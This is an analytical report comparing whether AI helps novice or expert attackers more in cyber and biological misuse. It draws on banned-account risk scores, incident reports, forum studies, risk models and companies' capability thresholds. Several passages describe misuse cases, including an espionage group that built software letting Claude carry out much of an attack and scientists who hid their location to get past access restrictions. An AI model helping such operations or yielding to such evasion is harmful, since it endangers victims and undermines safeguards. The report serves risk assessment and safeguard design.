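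Workplace levelling therefore applies best to hazardous tasks done on a computer, where an agent can do most of the work and quickly find out whether it succeeded. RAND's cyber trial tentatively supports this, even with chatbots. The Kenyan and medical trials are probably better guides to laboratory work, where users must describe what went wrong, choose among plausible explanations and wait days to learn whether they chose correctly.

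## Records of real misuse

Records of real misuse show who has tried to do harm with AI and, in some cases, what they achieved, whereas trials measure how much AI helps volunteers, most of whom would never attack anyone. Most published cases of misuse involve people who already had relevant skills, although one attacker of limited ability broke into hundreds of devices. The records have no control group, so they cannot show how much of any result was due to AI.

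### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a three-part risk score out of 100.

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
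| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the kind of interface used |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Claude itself graded each person's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, looking for expertise, operating skill and custom software. These are hard to judge from a record of someone's AI use, because an expert in a hurry may write a crude prompt and a beginner can paste in an expert-looking one that another model wrote.

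Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch cases such as an inexperienced user who produces a working attack tool with no clear intent to use it. They acknowledge that the total measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score does not measure uplift either, so a user who gains far more from AI can get a lower score. In an invented example, an expert with a clear plan to attack a hospital scores 60 (30 for threat, 5 for vulnerability and 25 for impact) but uses Claude only for routine scripts. A beginner with no particular target scores 50 (5, 35 and 10) but uses Claude to build a tool they could never have built alone.

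The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this to suggest that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score also includes what the model can do, so newer models could have raised the scores even if the users and their aims stayed the same.

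Counting accounts above a cutoff also makes the rise look larger. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would move the share of accounts above the cutoff from 33% to 56%.

What people used Claude for changed less, shifting somewhat over the year towards work inside victims' networks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67% of the accounts used it to write malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues report that more people of low and middling skill were doing work inside victims' networks, but their figures for the shift cover all skill levels together.

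### Skill and the rest of the score

Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The least skilled people used AI for an average of about 16 attack techniques, and the most skilled for about 20. Guru and colleagues conclude that an attacker's skill has become a poor guide to the risk they pose.

Levelling would produce a weak correlation like this, but so would several other things. Guru and colleagues did not score comparable attackers who worked without AI, so the correlation may have been just as weak before it. Grading errors would also weaken the correlation. If only half of the variation in the sophistication grades, and 70% of the variation in the rest of the score, reflected real differences between people, the true correlation would be about 0.47.

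The choice of accounts could also have made skill seem less important than it is. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 from the accounts Anthropic had banned because they had enough detail to identify the techniques involved. A beginner who gave up after a few failed requests would have left little to analyse, so the least skilled people in the sample may be unusually persistent or successful.

Leaving sophistication out of the score hardly changed the ranking of the accounts (rank correlation of 0.96). This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because sophistication is one of four elements in a part worth 35 points, so removing it could not have changed most totals by much.

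A state-sponsored group received the maximum score of 100 for an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used AI for 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack with little human direction. Guru and colleagues argue that this kind of orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from the rest better than technical skill does. But attackers need technical skill to build such software, at least until they can download a finished version.

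### State services, criminals and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The first trend listed in its cyber section is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The attackers in its main cyber cases had quite varied backgrounds.

| Attacker | Signs of existing skill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
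| Russian-speaking espionage group | Linked by public reporting to Midnight Blizzard, a known state group | Took over 300,000 identity records from one government authority and email from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Part of a criminal collective known for large data thefts | Took over a terabyte from one company and data on about 200 customer organisations from another |
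| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | The two studied computing, and one had worked as an intern at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations and took data from several |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Earlier break-ins at hotel-booking and financial platforms | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
| French-speaking activist working alone | Unclear | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

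At least four of the five had relevant experience or training. The activist is the most likely of the five to have become dangerous because of AI, and Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. But its evidence is what the person built and did with Claude, which doesn't show how skilled they were beforehand. They may already have been a capable programmer who lacked time or helpers.

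Anthropic says that each of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators and specialist knowledge a year earlier. This argument combines two effects of AI, because AI could replace the extra operators without replacing the knowledge of the person in charge. If an agent cuts an expert's work on each victim from 40 hours to four, the expert can attack ten times as many victims in the same time, but no one else has become able to attack. This would be amplification, even though one person now does the work of a team.

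Some of the evidence suggests that AI supplied knowledge as well as labour. In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that operators often set a general goal and left the details to AI, and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. Anyone can now download software that automates much of an attack, and several of the groups did. The success of agents on practice challenges makes it plausible that people with less experience could carry out such attacks, but these cases mostly involve experienced people.

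Even in the more automated operations, people still chose targets, reviewed results and made money from stolen data. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the more automated operations were not necessarily more harmful.

The same report describes four projects to develop conventional weapons, all by people who already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. These people had experience in one part of the work and used AI to fill a gap in another, like the biologist who cannot program. AI may have replaced expertise in software while making their existing expertise in weapons more useful.

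### An attacker of limited skill

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, provides clearer evidence about a less skilled attacker. AWS found that a Russian-speaking person or small group had used AI to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. It rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium.

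The attacker succeeded where basic security was poor, and in some cases then took complete sets of login details from the networks behind the devices. The attacker largely failed against better defences and moved on. AI produced technically accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled when a system differed from the plan, and could not repair a failed attack or think of another approach. In notes on one victim, the attacker described the most important systems as well protected.

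This pattern resembles the earlier calculation about retries. If only one automated attempt in a thousand succeeded, 600,000 attempts would still produce 600 victims. When each attempt takes little effort, an attacker with little skill can do widespread damage to badly defended organisations, but might still be unable to breach a particular well-defended one.

AWS could describe the attacker's failures in unusual detail because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and software on a publicly accessible server. A more skilled person would have been less likely to make that mistake. The case is good evidence that someone of limited ability can succeed with AI, but it doesn't show how common such people are among attackers who use AI. AWS judges that an attack on this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, although the attacker could already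 run standard hacking tools and the break-ins relied on weak passwords.

The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises another possible example from an earlier Anthropic report, in which North Korean operatives fraudulently obtained and kept remote jobs at large American companies. Claude helped them invent convincing backgrounds, pass hiring tests and deliver technical work. They kept the jobs, so their employers accepted the work at least for a time, which is better evidence of performance than a list of requests to a chatbot. The summary does not include the operatives' skill level without AI, so it is unclear how much of the work they could have done themselves.

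### Google and OpenAI

Evidence from other AI companies mostly concerns groups that were already active. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first case in which Google's investigators believed attackers had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Prominent criminals planned to use the attack against many victims, but Google found the flaw first and may have prevented this. The investigators inferred AI's role from features of the code, including an invented severity rating, and did not think the criminals had used Google's model.

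Google's investigators also found that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to look for software flaws. One group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. The investigators judged that the resulting collection of attacks would have been impractical to manage without AI. This looks like amplification, since a capable group could do more of what it already did.

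Google's investigators also say that AI lowers the barrier for attackers, but many of their detailed examples involve state-linked groups or established criminals. These groups may benefit most from AI, or they may be the ones that a threat intelligence team already watches. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described the benefits attackers got from AI in late 2025 as productivity gains in finding targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

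OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes attackers who added AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. One example is an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's investigators still found that attackers typically combined AI with more traditional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. These attackers could already run their operations without AI, so the cases are little evidence that AI creates new attackers.

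Fraud may be an exception, because persuading a victim often takes more language skill than technical skill. Police, security staff and members of the public report that criminals use AI for scams, and translation could help someone who does not speak the victim's language. But large frauds can still need a capable organisation. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio also hired people for video calls, which Claude could not do.

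### Discussions on criminal forums

Criminal forums add to AI companies' records of what people ask their models to do, because forum users tell each other about the tools they use and complain about ones that did not work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 forum discussions related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to group the discussions by topic and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. One researcher read more than 20,000 others.

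Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two possible futures. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", an individual could buy an AI system that does the work of a criminal gang. In the milder one, "Vibercrime", coding assistants make cybercrime easier to enter but leave the business largely unchanged. They found little sign of widespread disruption of either kind. The main effects were in areas that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

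AI mostly helped people who were already skilled. They used it to check for errors and write ordinary code, much as legitimate programmers do. People with little skill found it less useful than ready-made attack scripts, which they could already get from the forums. Criminals also sell each other complete services, so a buyer may not need to understand the technology.

A novice who can already download a working program gains little from having AI write one. Trials that compare AI with only ordinary internet search, or with no help, could therefore overstate how much AI adds for a would-be criminal with access to these forums.

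Beginners also valued the companionship and identity that came with learning from other hackers. Hughes and colleagues therefore think many people have overstated chatbots' role as hacking teachers. The researchers found many people asking for free access to AI products advertised to criminals, but very little discussion of whether those products had been useful.

The forum evidence covers far more people than the companies' case studies, but it also has gaps. Hughes and colleagues did not study state groups or serious organised crime. People may keep a profitable method to themselves. Beginners who get good answers from a chatbot also have less reason to ask questions on a forum, so if AI did help many beginners, the data could miss some of them.

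The main sample also ends before the AWS attacker's campaign began in January 2026. In a later sample that runs to July 2026, mentions of Claude rose rapidly early in the year, which suggests growing interest but not necessarily success. The two studies are compatible, since one attacker with low-to-medium skill can do a great deal of damage while most beginners on the forums get little from AI.

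### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, a group asked Claude for help with a grant application for research, planned for a military research institute, that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request, but Claude later helped edit the group's research documents. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a different virus. Safeguards restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

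Claude gave more substantial help in the third case, where Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The other two cases concerned toxins, and the researchers described their work largely as a search for medical treatments. Anthropic had designed its safeguards to keep novices from making known weapons, so they seldom interfered with these researchers, who were studying new compounds.

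The third case shows why written help may be worth more to a scientist than to a novice. The application described access to a high-containment laboratory, where the applicants could carry out the work. A novice might have got the same draft from Claude but would have had no laboratory to use it in. The draft probably saved the scientists time, but Anthropic does not report how long they would have taken without AI or whether their plan would have been worse.

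Outside experts warned against treating the cases as evidence of weapons programmes. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' earlier publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. He also pointed out that the viruses cause disease naturally in some regions, and that armed forces study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

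Some of the scientists had hidden their location or identity to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Koblentz said this could indicate a secret programme, but the scientists could equally have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also thought the cases were consistent with legitimate research.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research in the first case into a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it considers adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

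Novices may try to misuse AI for biology even though none appear in the five cases. Anthropic deliberately chose cases in which the user's purpose was hard to judge. It considers an open statement of harmful intent a sign of an unsophisticated user, and expects its safeguards to stop most requests that include one. A novice who openly asked for help with a weapon would therefore probably not have appeared among the five cases, whether or not AI could have helped.

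### Who appears in the records

Detection and publication can greatly change the apparent mix of attackers. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, a ratio of ten to one. If the company detects 30% of the novices but only 10% of the experts, who are better at hiding, its records contain 300 novices and 10 experts, a ratio of 30 to one. If it then publishes 1% of the novice cases and half of the expert cases, because the expert cases are more interesting, readers see three novices and five experts.

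Anthropic says that its published cases are notable and new, and "aren't typical misuse". Hughes and colleagues argue that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They also cite a rebuttal of Anthropic's account of the November 2025 espionage campaign, which suggests that many of the AI's attempts failed. Outside evidence can confirm that an attack happened without confirming what AI contributed. Microsoft, for example, separately described the methods behind part of the Russian espionage operation in July 2026.

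Each company also sees only part of what a person does. The AWS attacker used at least two commercial AI services, and other attackers ran models on their own computers, where no company could watch them. Nearly all the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its less capable models, so the report may understate what people could do with the strongest ones.

The number of requests also doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Anthropic found that most of the political propaganda it detected drew little or no genuine engagement, though in some cases the company had intervened before the campaign could build an audience.

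The most serious gap in these records is that nobody knows what the same people would have done without AI. If a novice with AI breaks into 10 organisations and an expert with AI breaks into 20, a company could record both results perfectly and still not know which of them had gained more from AI.

| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, as recorded | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Without AI, if AI narrowed the gap | 0 | 18 | 18 |
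| Without AI, if AI widened the gap | 9 | 12 | 3 |

Researchers could get closer to an answer by tracking the same attackers before and after they start using AI, although attackers also gain experience over time. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release. Other causes could explain the increase, and these totals don't show whether new attackers appeared or existing ones became more active.

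## Who becomes dangerous under each pattern

Whether novices or experts become more dangerous depends partly on which group gains more from AI, but also on how many people in each group would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do if they succeeded.

### Attempts, successes and harm

For either group, the expected harm is Nph, where N is the number of people who would try, p is their chance of success and h is the average harm from a success. The danger that AI adds is the increase in this product:

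Added danger = N′p′h′ − Nph

If AI changes only the chance of success, the added danger is the number of willing people times the percentage-point gain in that chance times the harm per success. The risk ratio is a poor guide to this danger because a chance that rises fivefold from one in a million is still only five in a million.

In the earlier invented example, AI raised the success rate by 8 percentage points for novices and 30 for experts. If every success does equal harm, AI adds more danger through novices than through experts when willing novices outnumber willing experts by more than 3.75 to 1 (30 divided by 8), and the table assumes a ratio of 10 to 1.

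| | Willing people | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Experts | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Experts produce four of the six successes without AI. With AI, the total rises to 17, and novices produce ten of them. AI widens the gap between expert and novice success rates, which is amplification, yet novices account for most of the added successes. Amplification therefore does not necessarily make experts the main danger.

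If an expert's success does ten times as much harm as a novice's, the experts' three added successes do as much harm as 30 novice successes, so experts add far more danger. Novices would then add more danger only if they outnumbered experts by more than 37.5 to 1.

AI could also increase the harm from each success. If it doubled the harm an expert does, from 10 units to 20, the ten experts would add 100 units of harm instead of 30. Uplift trials usually measure whether people succeed or how well they score, so they would not detect this increase.

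Nobody knows how many people are willing to carry out an attack. The United States has about 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 biology PhDs. If one person in a million in each group were willing, there would be about 300 willing novices and 0.2 willing experts, a ratio of 1,500 to one. This assumes that scientists are as likely as everyone else to want to attack.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made separate estimates for three groups. He considered "lone wolves" (individuals or groups of up to five) who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He compared a case without AI help to a hypothetical one in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps attackers plan.

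| | Number of people | Able to make a virus, without AI and with it | Would try each year, per million able | Attempts per century by people able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 1.8 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.6, 13.2 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.2, 4.0 |

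The last column is the product of the other three and leaves out the chance that someone stops the attack. PhDs gain 20 percentage points and graduates gain 10, so the gap between them widens. But graduates account for 73% of the added attempts and PhDs for 5%.

If Righetti's rates of willingness without AI applied to everyone in each group, there would be about 13 willing graduates for each willing PhD. That ratio is well above 3.75 and well below 37.5, so with the gains in the invented example, which group is more dangerous would depend on how much more harm an expert can do.

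Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% without further safeguards. The median estimates of the 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed his work were 0.1% and 0.6%. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13% because there is so little data. He also assumes the 10-point gain, and Active Site's laboratory trial found no comparable gain with mid-2025 models.

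### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model an attacker who has to complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, from low for weak attackers to nearly certain for the strongest. Attackers' power is distributed according to a power law, so weak attackers vastly outnumber strong ones.

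This model implies that any attack that happens would probably come from a powerful attacker, because weak attackers seldom complete every step. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak attackers for each strong one, and that a weak attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at each step and a strong one has a 90% chance. If an attack takes n steps, weak attackers succeed 10,000/3ⁿ times for each success by a strong one.

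| Number of steps | Weak attackers' successes per strong attacker's success | Weak attackers' share of all successes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 41 | 98% |

If AI reliably took over two of ten steps for everyone, weak attackers' share of successes would rise from 14% to 60%. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step mainly determines who can succeed. If each weak attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of completing one step, then even with perfect help on every other step, all 10,000 of them together would have only about a 1% chance of one success.

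Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that biology has such a step. He reasons that an attacker would need a new organism that spreads widely to cause a global catastrophe, and that nobody can calculate from its design how it would behave outside a laboratory. He estimates that finding out is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He also argues that AI cannot remove this problem, because the necessary information does not exist until someone collects it. If he is right, only well-resourced attackers who intend harm could succeed.

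Montague is replying to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says concluded that weak attackers pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they conclude this only for a shorter chain, and the opposite for a long one. Montague's own conclusion follows if his estimate of the difficulty is roughly right, but that estimate concerns new organisms and is based on theory rather than measurement. He expects known diseases to be less dangerous because defenders already understand them, but an outbreak could still kill many people even if it fell well short of a global catastrophe.

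### The skills of past attackers

The best-known biological attackers have had scientific training. Bruce Ivins, whom American investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, was a senior biodefence researcher. Scientists in a Swiss project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* knew of no other large-scale misuse of research in their field.

Training and money have not guaranteed success. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The blogger Eukaryote, reviewing a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writes that the biological programmes of Aum, the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa produced few military results.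 One reason was secrecy, which forced leaders to rely on managers whose work they could not easily check.

State scientists have tried to make weapons that a novice could hardly attempt. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes Soviet work on agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. This is some reason to expect an expert's success to do more harm than a novice's, although states have had more reason to fear that a weapon might spread to their own people.

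History suggests that expertise was usually necessary for an attack but often not enough. However, novices who were willing to attack but lacked the ability would leave little trace in the historical record, however many there were, so the record is weak evidence about what they would do if AI gave them the ability.

### Novices are numerous and hard to watch

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for focusing on people and groups with few resources. It says that many of them would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means, and that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically difficult. It also says that states would seldom release a biological weapon deliberately, and it attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidents and unauthorised releases. Its author calls these judgments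 heuristics and warns against taking the figures too literally.

Novices are also hard to detect. An intelligence agency can look for the staff, buildings and suppliers of a large weapons programme, but one person working at home may attract no attention until very late. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. The experts thought the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled attackers and states.

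Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the American defence agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, think the field concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

The large number of novices willing to cause harm adds to the danger from AI only if AI improves their chances of success. There is still little evidence that it does so in laboratory work.

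### Experts may become dangerous first

Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they can use a model before it is reliable enough for novices. By the time novices succeed with AI, experts may have been using the same abilities for years. If so, a company that waits for a trial to show that AI helps novices will apply safeguards late.

Suppose each of the ten experts and 100 novices in the first table makes one attempt a year, and AI helps the experts two years before it helps the novices. The experts will have six extra successes before the novices have any. After that, the novices will have eight extra successes a year and the experts three, so the novices' total will overtake the experts' after about 14 more months. The value of the early warning therefore depends on the length of the delay and on whether an expert's success does more harm than a novice's.

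The delay could be very short for digital work. Almost nobody at either skill level could finish RAND's harder cyber challenges with a chatbot, but an agent later solved them all. A change like that could help both groups within months. The delay could be much longer for laboratory work, because novices would still have to learn manual skills after the model's advice became good enough.

Some experts can already do the harmful work without AI, so AI makes them more dangerous only if it makes them faster, more successful or able to do something worse. Companies don't have to wait for novices to succeed in a laboratory before applying stricter safeguards. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, based on written tests and expert opinion, before Active Site's trial had begun. Expert trials would still be a useful addition, particularly if they measured time saved and the quality of new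 ideas, which novice trials cannot capture.

### People with some training

Science graduates, doctoral students and biologists from nearby fields fall between complete beginners and specialists. They can correct some of a model's mistakes, have laboratory or computing experience, and greatly outnumber specialists. They may lack only one or two of the skills a project needs, and a model could supply those.

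This group matters most by Righetti's estimates. In his model, graduates outnumber laboratory-trained biology PhDs by more than 130 to 1, and AI raises the share of graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. Anthropic's crop-disease exercises also suggest that scientists from nearby fields can write plans about as good as specialists' when both have a strong AI model.

But the result depends heavily on the assumed 10-point gain. If the gain were only 1 point, the graduates' attempts in Righetti's model would fall from 13.2 per century to about 2.4, not far above the PhDs' 1.8. Many of Active Site's participants already knew some biology and still gained little from AI, though people with more laboratory practice might have gained more.

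Studies may overlook this group partly because they define novices and experts differently. A trial with three or four levels of training, each tested with and without AI, would show whether people with intermediate training gain the most.

### Access and intent when agents do the work

Once an agent can complete an attack by itself, the operator's skill adds little, and the danger depends mainly on who can get the agent and wants to use it. Almost every willing person could then have roughly the same chance of success. If all 110 people in the first table succeeded 70% of the time, novices would account for 70 successes and experts for seven. This pattern has the most support in computer security, where the latest models have broken into well-protected simulated networks without human help.

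Against real targets, however, experts might still be better at avoiding detection or directing an agent through an unusual system. Even before AI, skill may have mattered less than this argument assumes, because criminals could already buy ready-made tools and services.

In biology, people need access to a laboratory as well as an account with an AI company. Ho and Berg cite virologists who point out that the necessary laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. They also give the counterargument that quite a lot of people already have access to such facilities. Most of those people are trained scientists or students, so the concern about laboratory access is mainly about people with training. That would change if automated laboratories accepted orders for experiments without checking who the customers were or what the work was for.

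### How companies define their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have a separate threshold for helping experts. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Help for less skilled people | Help for experts |
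|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them | Can replace the scarce expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons |
| OpenAI | "High": gives meaningful help to people with a basic relevant background, enabling them to create known threats | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
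| Google | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm; a lower level covers significant but less than severe harm | No separate threshold |

Many of the graduates in Righetti's middle group would have what Anthropic and OpenAI call basic technical backgrounds. A model that helped graduates but was useless to people without a degree could therefore cross both companies' novice thresholds. Google's threshold could also cover a scientist working alone on a small budget, because Google classifies attackers by resources instead of training.

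Anthropic's expert threshold is demanding. For a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the model must replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic said it revised the definition in May 2026 to track the threat more closely, and ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The newer wording could leave a gap, since a model might save a team of ordinary scientists years of work without replacing a leading specialist.

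The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it to the tools available in 2021, Google compares it to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its expert threshold, compares it to the best AI models of 2023. A trial whose control group has today's internet doesn't match any of these exactly.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks do not mention the user's training. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Google's cyber threshold also applies regardless of who the user is, since it depends on the added harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explicitly covers both patterns,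 since its definition of cyber risk includes lower barriers for attackers and greater impact from their operations.

Anthropic treats several of its 2026 models as having crossed its novice threshold, but judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the expert one. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology as a precaution. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. Google's framework does not record which Gemini models have reached its levels.

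OpenAI and Anthropic also plan different responses to a model that crosses an expert threshold. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Anthropic plans to apply at least its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including better protection against model theft, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

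Some models may not undergo any comparable test. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

### Matching safeguards to the pattern

A safeguard that works well against novices can leave experts as the main remaining danger. Suppose refusals remove 90% of the novices' gain in the first table but only 20% of the experts', because experts need less help and their requests look more like ordinary research.

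| | Added successes | Added successes with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 8 | 0.8 |
| Experts | 3 | 2.4 |
| Experts' share | 27% | 75% |

Refusals prevent most of the added successes in this example, so they are well worth having. But the company would then need to focus on the danger from experts, even though novices were originally the larger danger. Refusals also work only on models whose developers control access. Capable models that anyone can download are some months behind the best closed ones, so refusals on closed models may delay access to a dangerous ability more than they prevent it.

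Verified access lets a company refuse the general public while still helping professionals. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its filters. This works well if AI helps novices most (levelling), because few novices could show that they need hazardous information for their work. It works less well if AI helps experts most (amplification), because the people who gain most may be professionals who pass the check, as a researcher like Ivins probably would have.

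Under amplification, verification has to establish more than a user's competence. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that safeguards will need "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", along with stored records that could reveal misuse. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's published cases had hidden their location or identity, so institutional signals would need to be hard to fake. An institution can also confirm someone's job without knowing what that person intends.

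Screening purchases of synthetic DNA checks buyers when they try to obtain physical material, whichever AI model they used. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2022) published an estimate that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. That estimate assumes every supplier screens, but Righetti notes that some do not screen at all. Novices would find it hardest to give a plausible reason for a suspicious order. Screening would do less to stop experts whose laboratories already had legitimate access to dangerous materials.

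Monitoring works better against a few capable attackers than against many weak ones. Montague would put intelligence gathering ahead of broad controls on access because he thinks only a large programme could cause a catastrophe, and such a programme leaves large traces. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* also favours more intelligence work, but to find and disrupt poorly resourced groups. If novices are the main danger, an intelligence agency would have to find a few willing people among millions, and even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm it. If one person in a million were dangerous and a test wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous person.

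Once agents do most of the work in a cyberattack, faster patching (repairing software flaws before attackers can use them) is a suitable defence because it lowers the chance of success for both novices and experts and doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker. OpenAI wants advanced models to help defenders find and fix flaws first. Google cites the potential for automated defence as one reason it doesn't recommend even stricter protection against theft of models with dangerous cyber abilities. Basic security measures would have stopped much of the low-skilled attacker's campaign that AWS described. Patching would help less with old or specialised equipment that owners seldom update.

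Biology has no equally quick repair, so several partial barriers have to work together. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* recommends placing safeguards at several steps on the way to harm, which would protect against threats with and without AI. If two independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, 1% get through. If one AI model helps attackers with both barriers, so that each stops only half, 25% get through. Testing the model's help with each barrier separately would show a fivefold increase in attempts that get past that barrier, but could miss the 25-fold increase in attempts that get past both.
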